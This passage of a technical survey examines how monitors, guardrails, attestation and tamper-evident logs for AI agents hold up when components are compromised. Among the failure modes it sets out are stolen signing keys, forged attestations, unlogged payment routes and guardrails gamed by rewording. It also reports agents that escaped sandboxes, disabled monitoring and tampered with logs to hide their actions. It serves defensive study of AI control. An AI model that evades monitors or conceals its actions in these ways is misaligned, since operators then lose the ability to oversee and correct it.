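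Two related designs for agents that manage cloud infrastructure illustrate the difference. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate that examines each change an agent proposes and signs a permit for those it accepts. He and Yu call the permit a certificate, but it authorizes one action and is not a proof or a statistical bound. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adds an enforcement point, a broker that acts only on a valid permit and is the only component on the agent's path with credentials to make changes.

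The broker responds strictly to failures it can detect. It refuses high-risk changes if it can't reach the service that announces revocations or can't read the current state of the target system. If it crashes when the change may already have happened, it treats the permit as used unless evidence from the target system shows that nothing changed.

These rules provide no protection if an attacker takes over the gate. The argument that agents cannot get around the gate assumes that the gate's private signing key is safe. Anyone with the key can sign a permit for any change, with the current policy version and a suitable time window. The broker then finds a valid signature on a permit that matches the request, and carries out the change. Failing closed does not help here because it depends on something detecting a fault, and every check passes.

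An attacker may not need to compromise the gate. Each permit in the Sovereign Assurance Boundary contains a digest of the evidence behind it, such as measurements that show an outage. The gate can detect evidence that is unsigned or in the wrong format, but He and Yu acknowledge a residual risk from false evidence signed by an authorised source that has been compromised. If a measurement service falsely reports an outage, the gate may accept an emergency change to the firewall and issue a permit containing a digest of the false report.

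He and Yu place the evidence collector outside the trusted computing base. This is right for the guarantee that no change takes place without a valid permit, because false evidence does not break that guarantee. An operator who also wants to claim that every change had a real justification has to count the evidence sources as trusted. The component that scores how serious a change would be also has to be counted as trusted, because a score that is too low can send a dangerous proposal through lighter checks. Fixed rules about certain types of action limit this risk, but only for those types.

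*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that write to databases. Trusted components called mediators record every input the agent receives, and a cryptographic seal protects the record. The seal shows that a mediator produced the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the inputs were true or still apply. A supplier's safety certificate, for example, remains the same file after the issuer revokes it. The system therefore stores the file's contents and the reason it counted as current as separate facts. Under its strict setting, both must still hold when the database makes the change permanent. This deals with outdated evidence, but the design assumes that the mediators are sound. A compromised mediator violates that assumption, as does any input that reaches the agent without passing through one.

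### What Airlock preserves after its monitor is compromised

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent and its monitor in separate virtual machines and uses hardware to isolate them from each other and from the host computer. All the agent's files and network connections go through the monitor's machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent's whole machine, including its kernel, is still subject to the monitor's policies. Unlike KAIROS, Airlock does not have to trust the host's operating system.

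If the attacker also takes over the monitor's machine, enforcement ends and the user's passwords and keys are no longer safe. The monitor regularly copies its log to an outside append-only ledger, so the attacker can add entries but cannot change the history already recorded there.

The attacker may still be able to hide activity from the last few seconds before the takeover, because file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups can go ahead before the ledger records them. The ledger records each new encrypted web connection before it opens, so it includes every one that opened before the takeover. Entries written after the takeover cannot serve as evidence, because the attacker controls the programs that write them. These entries may look normal, so an investigator has to date the takeover from another source.

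Airlock has another fallback in case an agent bypasses the monitor. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the monitor replaces with real ones in approved requests. In the earlier payments example, a script that contacted the bank directly would reach it but could not log in.

Both fallbacks are weaker than the original guarantee, and an operator should state them separately. The claim "no forbidden connection opened" requires the monitor to be sound throughout, whereas "the record of connections before noon is unaltered" requires only a sound ledger. For that record to be complete and true as well, the monitor must have been sound until noon.

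Abdollahi and colleagues could test the design only on emulators and a substitute board, because no commercial processor yet had the Arm features it needs. On the board, the connection between the two machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection within one machine.

### What to withdraw, and from what date

Suppose an attacker takes over a payment monitor's policy engine on Monday, and the operator discovers this on Thursday. The operator has several things to withdraw or check:

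- *Unused permits.* The operator should cancel every permit that relies on the policy engine's approval, since nobody can tell the genuine approvals from the others by their signatures.
- *Completed actions.* Revocation cannot bring back a payment. Somebody has to compare the payments since Monday with a source that the attacker did not control, such as the bank's statement.
- *The safety certificate.* The claim that no forbidden payment went out is void from Monday, not from Thursday. If nobody can date the takeover, the claim is void from the last moment at which independent evidence showed that the engine was sound.
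- *Later results that used the engine's output.* If the attacker let extra payments through, the daily counter may be right, but any report that lists those payments as approved is wrong. A threshold that the operator calibrated on that week's verdicts remains suspect for as long as it is in use.

The previous week's certificate can stand as long as its records are intact. Guarantees that never relied on the policy engine can also stand, which is a practical reason to keep a separate fault tree for each guarantee.

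The Sovereign Execution Broker cancels unused permits with a single counter, the revocation epoch. Each permit carries the value that the counter had when the gate signed it, and the broker acts only if

epoch in the permit = current epoch.

When the operator raises the counter by one, every outstanding permit becomes invalid, so nobody has to distribute a list of cancelled ones. However, agents with legitimate permits have to apply again. For the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, He and Yu also require narrower measures, such as replacing one key or suspending one part of the infrastructure.

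The broker fetches the current epoch every five seconds and caches it for up to five seconds, so it may accept a revoked permit for about five seconds after the epoch changes. If it loses contact with the revocation service, the cached epoch expires and the broker refuses everything.

Revocation doesn't cancel a credential that the broker has already obtained, because the broker checks the epoch before obtaining it. The broker gets a temporary credential from the cloud platform for each approved change. These credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest period AWS allows. In the worst case, a leaked credential could remain usable for about 905 seconds (15 minutes) after revocation. To reduce the danger, He and Yu limit each credential to the approved type of action and resource.

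Raising the epoch counter doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the gate's signing key, because the attacker can sign new permits with the new epoch. The operator has to replace the key and make the broker reject the old one. An attacker who controls the revocation service can keep reporting the old epoch. The service remains reachable and reports no change, so the broker does not fail closed. This is why He and Yu count the revocation service among the trusted components.

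### Assumptions that proved false in practice

In the summer of 2026, several advisories described faults in widely available software for building agents. Each fault contradicts an assumption that a certificate might have relied on.

A check on the model's replies can control tool use only if every tool call follows a decision by the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents. A logged-in user could run an agent's tools without involving the model, and so bypass the security controls attached to that step. The user could run only the tools that the operator had configured for that agent. A spending cap inside the payment tool would still have applied, but a check on the model's replies would not.

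AWS fixed the fault on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything, but the fix does not repair earlier certificates that relied on the missing check. The bulletin lists the service as affected before 31 July 2026 and gives no starting date. An operator who relied on the check therefore has to treat all use before that date as uncovered, or search other records for calls that cannot be traced to a model step.

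NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in Google's Agent Development Kit that let anyone who could insert events into a session's history forge a user's confirmation and run tools without permission. The software did not compare the confirmation with the original request, a check that SecureClaw's fingerprint enforces. Google rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. An operator who relied on human approval for risky actions could not have been sure that a human gave the approvals recorded in the log.

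*The monitor can identify where a request came from.* NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes an add-on that connects a coding agent inside a sandbox to tools on the host computer. Other programs could pass the add-on's check for approved callers, so untrusted code in the sandbox could use the host's tools. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had asked for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* covers a closely related fault in Vercel software and rates it 6.3. After the repair, each call needs a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool and input in an event from the model.

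*The check covers everything that affects the result.* AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a web-request tool for agents. Operators could restrict a credential to approved hosts, but the model could control another network setting of the same request. AWS classifies the fault as incorrect authorization. Ma and Schmid's proof assumes that the approved request includes every field that can change the outcome.

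When an agent escapes its sandbox, any claim that the sandbox contained it no longer holds. If escaped agents can also reach one another, a risk estimate that treats them as independent no longer holds either. An OpenAI report, which Abdollahi and colleagues cite as evidence that the threat is real, describes several cases in which agents escaped from different sandboxes during training.

Abdollahi and colleagues add that follow-up audits found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal their actions. This breaks the assumption that the monitoring layer is intact.

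A claim that a sandbox contains an agent assumes that the sandbox is configured correctly, but its configuration is easy to leave off a list of trusted components. Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting misconfigurations as well as bugs, so an error in the settings can be enough to invalidate the claim.

A trusted monitor can itself cause harm when it fails. The best-known example does not involve AI agents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its monitoring software, which runs partly in the Windows kernel. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its program for checking such updates had let this one through. The failure was immediately obvious, and the company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half,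 but many of the computers that had already crashed still needed repair by hand.

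## Attestation and tamper-evident logs: what cryptography shows about the monitor

A compromised monitor can keep returning verdicts that look normal, and the people who rely on it usually can't inspect the machine it runs on. Cryptography can give them a hardware-signed statement of which code a protected environment loaded (remote attestation) and a log in which they can detect later changes to entries (a tamper-evident log). Neither can establish that the instrumentation records every relevant action.

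### Remote attestation step by step

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who takes advice from an agent that somebody else runs. The developer claims that a guardrail, a runtime monitor, filters all of the agent's responses and tool calls. The developer may have skipped or altered the guardrail, and the user can't inspect the agent to find out because its prompts are a trade secret.

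The proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that the other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The proof takes four steps:

- *Measure.* The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program *f*, which handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. When the protected environment loads *f*, it computes a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two inputs that share one. The private agent loads afterwards and is not part of *m*.
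- *Commit.* The program runs the agent on the user's input *x*, applies the guardrail and obtains a response *r*. It then computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the proof to this one exchange.
- *Sign.* The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the developer cannot reach.
- *Check.* The user verifies the signature against the platform's published certificate, compares *m* with the value expected for the public source code, and recomputes *d* from the message sent and the response received.

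The proof depends on *f* being public. Anyone can read the code and confirm that *f* computes *d* from the real input and response rather than from values the developer supplies.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents running GPT-5.1, inside Nitro Enclaves, AWS's trusted execution environment. They simulated three kinds of cheating. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in all 10 trials, changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100, and changing the response produced the wrong hash in all 100. These results follow from the mathematics of hashes and signatures, so the trials mainly show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly.

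Running inside the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check, which is acceptable for a chatbot. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the environment has to hold the guardrail's entire software stack, including an operating-system kernel.

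### Why a valid attestation is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety, chiefly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and each of those could still have come with a valid attestation.

A dishonest developer can deliberately exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Since the guardrail has to be public, the developer can run their own copy and try different wordings until a misleading answer passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. The developer could also run the agent several times and deliver whichever response the guardrail passed.

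The unmeasured agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the protected environment, it may be able to switch off the guardrail after the platform has measured the program. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, which aren't executable, and removing any vulnerabilities from the measured program.

In their experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that *f* contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore shows that *f* sent the text to that service and used the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The measured code can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service.

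An attestation also covers only the run that produced it. A developer could answer users through the attested program while a second, unguarded copy of the agent moves money. The attested monitor would be the right program and would run correctly, but complete mediation would fail. Attestation rules out a substituted program, so of the six conditions listed earlier for a theorem about the record to hold in the world, it helps most with correct aggregation and correct enforcement. It does not ensure that every action reaches the monitor.

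### Where the trust goes

With attestation, the user no longer has to take the developer's word about the guardrail, but has to trust the hardware maker, the cloud provider, the expected measurement and the measured code.

In the Nitro experiment, the hardware maker and the cloud provider are largely the same party, since AWS's software takes the measurement and protects the signing keys. Jin and colleagues argue that this avoids bringing in a separate auditor, because the developer already depends on AWS. This seems a good trade for the user too, since AWS has much less reason than the developer to fake a guardrail.

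A user who copies the expected measurement from the developer's website gains almost no assurance, because a dishonest developer can publish the measurement of the altered program, which will match the attested value. Someone independent of the developer has to compute the expected measurement from the source code, and do so again after every update.

Attestation gives no evidence about the last item, the correctness of the measured code. A payment monitor that adds amounts incorrectly still has a stable measurement. To show that the code is correct, an operator needs testing or formal proof, which the later discussion of verified components covers.

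### Attacks on trusted hardware since 2025

The procedure fails if an attacker obtains the platform's signing key. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three need physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also works on the latest machines (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

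The TEE.fail team forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and the standard check accepted it at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum. SecurityWeek reported that stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protected computing, so that an AI workload runs without any protection. A forged attestation can give a user the expected measurement and a valid signature even if the guardrail never ran.

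AMD and Intel both replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) therefore announces no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds similarly to a related report. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position, although Intel had acknowledged that WireTap and Battering RAM could be used against attestation keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires changing the processor, so machines already in use will remain exposed. A vendor can still choose to mitigate an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that also needs physical access, for which AMD released mitigations in December 2025.

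Schneier objects that these environments are supposed to withstand physical access. Whether the objection matters for a particular monitor depends on who has the machine. These attacks do little to help a developer fake a guardrail on a server rented from a cloud provider, because the developer can't open its case. But a developer who runs an affected processor in the office can open the case, and the attestation was meant to check that developer's claims. *TEE Anchor* says that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, and it proposes that an organisation endorse the machine. This is sensible, but it makes the chain of trust depend again on an organisation's word.

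Other attacks need no physical access, so physical security does not prevent them. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw in AMD server processors that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone could extract a root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan generation of processors. For an operator who uses attestation to avoid trusting the cloud provider, these two results matter more than the physical attacks.

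With attestation, the bound δ + *q* from earlier includes the probability that somebody can forge an attestation instead of the probability that somebody swapped the monitor's code. The probability of forgery is usually smaller, but these results show that it is far above the negligible values that cryptographic proofs suggest.

### Attesting behaviour instead of code

An agent running the expected code can still cause harm if an attacker controls what it reads. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on supercomputers, where many users share storage and an agent has all the permissions of the person who started it. Someone can hide an instruction in a shared data file, and an agent that reads it may then send research data out through its ordinary encrypted connection to a language model. Identity and permission checks don't detect this because the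 agent is a legitimate program with valid credentials.

The AEGIS system attests the agent's behaviour. Before a job starts, the operator supplies a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and limits how much data it may send. A collector on each computer then records the agent's system calls through the kernel. Every second, the collector signs a bundle containing the files accessed, the data volumes and a hash of the process's state, and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and records its decision in a hash-chained log. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut its access to shared storage, suspend it or end it.

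The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon after, the verifier can raise an alert even if each agent stayed within its own profile. When Li and colleagues removed this comparison in a controlled test, AEGIS missed the attack in which two agents cooperated.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected four types of attack in three trials each, typically 500 milliseconds after the violation. The delay was this long because each attack started halfway through a one-second reporting interval, and an attack at the start of an interval could run for twice as long. By the time of detection, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is tiny compared with a research dataset but enough for a password or an encryption key. Shortening the interval to 100 milliseconds reduced the delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor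 use from 0.04% to 0.44%. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action.

Li and colleagues state that AEGIS does not prevent the first harmful step and that any gap in the profile leaves a gap in the protection. They also assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are sound. This last assumption distinguishes AEGIS from the guardrail proof, in which a key outside the developer's control signs the measurement. In AEGIS, ordinary software on the monitored computer signs the evidence, so an attacker with full control of that computer could sign a report of perfect behaviour every second.

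### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log protects records after somebody has written them. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

The last fingerprint therefore depends on the whole history. We can follow this by hand with a toy hash that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero. A real log needs a function such as SHA-256, because anyone can find collisions in the toy one.

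Suppose an assistant makes payments of $400, $300 and $200. The fingerprints are 400, 109 and 963. The log's keeper signs the last fingerprint, 963, together with the number of entries, and sends this checkpoint to somebody independent for safekeeping.

| What happened | Amounts in the log | Fingerprints | Checkpoint | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | $400, $300, $200 | 400, 109, 963 | 963, three entries | Match |
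| Somebody later changes $300 to $30 | $400, $30, $200 | 400, 836, 70 | 963, three entries | Mismatch |
| The $300 payment never reached the log | $400, $200 | 400, 9 | 9, two entries | Match |

In the second row, the attacker has recomputed the later fingerprints so that the edited log is consistent with itself, but the last fingerprint is now 70 and the checkpoint still holds 963. In the third row, the assistant made the $300 payment through a script with no hook. The keeper honestly signed a log of two entries, so the numbering has no gap and every check succeeds. A better hash function or signature would not change this result.

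An attacker who can edit the stored log but lacks the key cannot sign the new value 70. If the attacker has stolen the key, only the independent checkpoint, copied off-site earlier, exposes the change. The checkpoint also exposes deletion of the last entry, which the log alone would not reveal because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026), which specifies signed records for the work of coding agents, states that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it. The record may still omit relevant facts or contain false claims.

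### Five trusted parts and what lies outside them

*Agent-Native Telemetry*, cited earlier for a verifier that warns agents about lost records, builds a full logging system on this principle. Each machine numbers its records, groups them into batches of 256 by default, signs each batch and includes the hash of the previous one. A collector checks the signature, the numbering and the link before it adds a batch to the log. It also periodically sends a signed checkpoint to separate storage. When somebody queries the log, the verifier repeats the checks and labels the answer "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap". All this adds less than one byte per record.

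In 500 trials, the researchers altered the stored log by flipping bits, removing records, creating gaps between batches and cutting off the end. The verifier detected every change. An attacker who controlled the storage therefore could not alter the log undetected, except by cutting off records written since the latest checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 1,024 records, as in the paper's cost estimate, about a thousand recent records could disappear this way.

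The system removes storage and network from the trusted computing base, and five parts remain in it:

- the software that creates the records on each machine, with its signing key
- the collector's batch verifier
- the signer of the independent checkpoints, with its key
- the verifier that checks a range of records when somebody reads it
- the policy on who may publish which record formats.

The guarantee does not cover compromised machines, rogue collectors, stolen signing keys or events that an application never passes to the recording software. For example, a rogue collector could stop accepting one machine's records at noon and sign checkpoints that show the machine's history ending then. None of the 500 trials involved a failure of a trusted part, so the perfect score doesn't measure how likely such failures are.

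The paper also proves that if the verifier labels a range complete and a search for some event finds nothing, then no such event "was observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation" in that period. This is useful because someone reading an ordinary log can't tell whether an hour without records was quiet or its records were lost. But the theorem covers only accepted records, so a search of the two-entry log above for a $300 payment would find nothing, and the verifier would correctly label the answer complete.

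### Certifying a finished run

Some designs use such a log to issue a signed verdict about a whole run. In *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), the verdict is an execution attestation certificate. Unlike a safety certificate, it covers one finished run and gives no bound on what the agent will do next.

A contract lists what the agent may do during the run and for how long. A gateway allows or refuses each action, a recorder keeps a hash-chained log, and a separate effector carries out the allowed actions. The gateway signs the certificate only if the log passes several checks. A valid contract must have authorised the run, and every effect must follow an approval that covers it. The log must contain no lasting effect after a refusal, its hash chain must be intact, and the recorded inputs must match what a later replay will need.

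Rhodes and Kang bound the chance that a run passes these checks although it broke one of the promised properties. The bound is

cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here ε_tc is the probability that an effect is missing from the log, ε_dep the probability that the run used an undeclared input, and ε_clock the probability that the recorder's clock ran backwards. The cryptographic terms are negligible, so the bound is in practice the sum of these three probabilities, all of failures that cryptography cannot prevent. This sum is the *q* of the earlier derivation, and more designers should include it in their theorems, as Rhodes and Kang do. But they assume that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder, so an operator has to add terms for both.

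Two rules keep ε_tc small. Only the effector holds credentials that can change anything, and it must receive a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. Under these rules, no effect can be missing from the log. The script that paid $300 without a log entry would have had no bank credentials, so it could not have paid anything. A leaked credential would break this guarantee, so it counts towards ε_tc.

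In tests with 10,000 trials for each type of attack, the checks rejected every run in which something had bypassed the gateway or altered the log. Rhodes and Kang say that this result follows from the construction and confirms only that the mechanism works. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the running time of a very short task and 4% of that of a batch of 50 parallel tasks. Rhodes and Kang also state that a harmful run can receive a valid certificate if the contract permits the harmful action.

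### Assigning responsibility after an accident

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, study how to determine, after a run, which agents and machines were responsible for an accident they caused together, and how much. Each agent signs its messages, names the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages at regular intervals under a Merkle commitment, a single hash that depends on every message in the interval.

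Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then finds the smallest set of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm, and replays the run without them to confirm this. In the simplest case, the degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of commands in that set. If two commands were each enough to make a robot arm hit a worker, both would have to be removed to prevent the collision, so each sender gets a degree of 1/2.

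Suppose somebody deletes one of the two commands, and a delivery receipt shows that a message is missing. If the missing message was an equally harmful command, the other sender's degree is 1/2. If it was harmless, the degree is 1. Audita reports the range from 1/2 to 1 and flags the gap. Du and Chen prove that deleting messages can widen an agent's range but never raise its lower end, as long as all of the agent's own messages pass verification. Forged messages fail verification and leave the result unchanged.

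A dishonest participant with a valid key is harder to deal with. It can follow the rule "issue the harmful command only if the other agent has sent a message, and cite that message". The innocent agent's message is then a real cause of the accident, and the replay confirms it. Du and Chen therefore separate involvement from blame, and Audita assigns blame to an agent only if its own verified conduct also broke a duty registered in advance.

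These results assume that the operator can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Exact reruns require fixed model weights and a carefully controlled server. With a commercial model accessed through an API, Audita can offer only statistical confirmation from repeated runs. An auditor who works from the record alone cannot detect influence outside the channel, such as a note that one agent leaves for another in a shared folder.

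An execution attestation certificate therefore concerns permission, while an Audita verdict concerns cause and duty. A run can lead to an accident even if every step was approved, and it can break its contract without hurting anyone. Both the certificate and the verdict need a complete record. Rhodes and Kang include a term in their bound for the risk of an incomplete record, whereas Du and Chen make the guarantee conditional on a complete channel.

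### Evidence after the event and prevention before it

The systems differ in whether anything can stop a harmful action before it takes effect.

| System | When the evidence exists | What can stop the action itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail proof (Jin and colleagues) | With each response | The guardrail inside the measured program |
| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | Up to one interval after the action | Nothing; containment limits later actions |
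| *Agent-Native Telemetry* | Once the collector accepts the record | Nothing |
| Execution attestation (Rhodes and Kang) | A log entry before each effect, a certificate after the run | The gateway's refusal, or a missing acknowledgement from the recorder |
| Audita (Du and Chen) | After the harm | Nothing |

If the effector pays before writing the log entry, a crash or an attacker can intervene between the two steps and leave the payment unrecorded. If it must wait for the recorder to acknowledge the entry before paying, every payment has an entry, but the agent stops whenever the recorder is down. Airlock uses this second order for new encrypted connections. An entry proves only that the payment was recorded, and preventing a forbidden payment depends on the gateway's decision.

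An operator can also use attestation preventively by checking it at the start. A bank, or a service that stores passwords, could refuse to give payment credentials to any program whose measurement differs from the approved monitor's. An altered monitor then could not make payments, whereas a user who checks an attestation after receiving a bad answer is too late to prevent it. The forged attestations described above would also defeat this check.

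Late evidence still improves a guarantee if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, a component that failed silently for 100 days out of every 1,100 was faulty about 9% of the time. If the failure leaves a trace in a log that an auditor checks every day, the fault lasts at most a day and the share drops to about 0.1%. This assumes that the auditor does check and that the log can reveal the fault. The log can't reveal an unhooked payment route, so the route can stay open for the full 100 days, or for years, even though the log passes every daily check.

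## Dividing trust among independent monitors

Attestation and logs help people discover that a monitor has failed, but the guarantee still depends on that one monitor. An operator can instead run several monitors and carry out an action only when a required number of them, called a quorum, approve it. A single faulty monitor then cannot let a forbidden payment through unless the same fault affects the others.

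### How many monitors a quorum needs

Let *f* be the number of faulty monitors the operator wants to tolerate. A faulty monitor may crash, make mistakes or obey an attacker.

If up to *f* monitors may be faulty and every monitor must approve an action, *f* + 1 monitors are enough to stop a forbidden one. But, as with the any-flag rule, one faulty monitor can block the agent. Majority voting avoids this with 2*f* + 1 monitors, since the *f* + 1 sound monitors outvote the rest. Three monitors tolerate one fault and five tolerate two. This works if the sound monitors all judge the same request against the same history, and if the component that counts the votes is reliable.

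The earlier example of two parallel $600 payments under a $1,000 cap shows what happens when the histories differ. Suppose three monitors enforce the cap and any two can approve a payment. Monitor A receives payment 1 before payment 2, so it approves payment 1 and refuses payment 2. Monitor B receives them in the opposite order and approves only payment 2. An attacker controls monitor C, which approves both. Each payment has two approvals, so both go through, for a total of $1,200.

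Adding a fourth monitor and requiring three approvals for each payment solves the problem. Any two groups of three monitors out of four share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty. Both payments could go out only if a sound monitor approved both, which it never does.

The general rule follows from the same overlap. With *n* monitors, *f* of them may stay silent, so a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members. Two quorums of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* monitors, and the overlap must contain a sound one:

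*n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

There must therefore be 3*f* + 1 monitors when they have to agree among themselves on the order of events over a network with unpredictable delays. The votes may also split so that neither payment gets three approvals, which an agreement protocol settles with further rounds of voting. If the bank puts the payments in order and shows every monitor the same order, 2*f* + 1 monitors are enough again.

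### Two out of three with a shared cause

Suppose each of three monitors has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a forbidden payment, and the payment goes out if at least two approve. If the monitors fail independently, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

about 34 times better than a single monitor.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each monitor's failures has a cause that affects all the monitors at once. With β = 0.1, the shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each monitor fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The total is then approximately

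0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012.

This failure probability is only about eight times lower than a single monitor's, and the shared cause accounts for four fifths of it. Five monitors with a majority vote would reduce the independent part to about 0.000007, but the total would stay just above 0.001. Keeping three monitors and halving β would reduce the total to about 0.0008. Once a few monitors are in place, removing something they share usually helps more than adding another monitor.

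### Programs written separately

One way to make β smaller is to have different people write each monitor. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, a decision problem from missile defence. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

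In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed on the same input for 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption with high confidence.

Algirdas Avižienis and others who had developed the method objected that the students had not followed a rigorous development process, and that better testing would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. In their data, three randomly chosen programs with a majority vote failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

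Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already proposed in 1985 that programmers working independently make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others for almost everybody. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that programs built by deliberately different methods may tend to fail on different inputs. Using different methods is therefore more promising than only using different programmers.

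### Language models that make the same mistakes

Operators who use language models as judges often choose models from different companies, hoping their errors will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the formula for effective numbers given earlier.

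All nine judges were wrong on 51 examples, when fewer than one such example would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of equally accurate, independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap.

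These examples come from a dataset built to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are probably reasonable readings that most people did not choose. The result is more convincing because the effective number was also about two on a task about preferred answers, but neither task involved judging an agent's actions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for grading, and switching to each vendor's better model did not remove the correlation. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but an operator should not expect the remaining mistakes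 to be independent.

The agent and its monitor can share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. An operator who uses one company's models for both the agent and the judge should therefore measure how much the judge overrates the agent before relying on its ratings.

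### Counting independent evidence instead of votes

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) responds to this problem with PIEQ, a system that controls changes that agents propose to infrastructure such as databases. PIEQ counts independent lines of physical evidence instead of the models' votes, no matter how many agents present that evidence.

Suppose a database has one primary copy, which accepts changes, and two replicas. The primary stops answering queries. If it has crashed, the agent should promote a replica. If only its network connection has failed, promotion would create two primaries that accept conflicting changes. Five agents that read the same failed health check can't distinguish these cases, even if they all agree.

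PIEQ groups its sensors into failure domains, sets of sensors that one fault could affect together. In this example, the database query, a separate management connection and a service that records the current primary each form a domain. Collectors sign every observation. An agent then submits a proof that uses rules the operator wrote to derive a conclusion from signed observations, and an ordinary program checks the proof.

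The checker looks for the largest set of complete proofs, no two of which share a domain, collector or observation. Suppose there are three observations, each from a different domain. One proof uses observations 1 and 2, another uses 2 and 3, and a third uses 1 and 3. Every pair of proofs shares an observation, so PIEQ counts one line of evidence, although a simpler count would give three.

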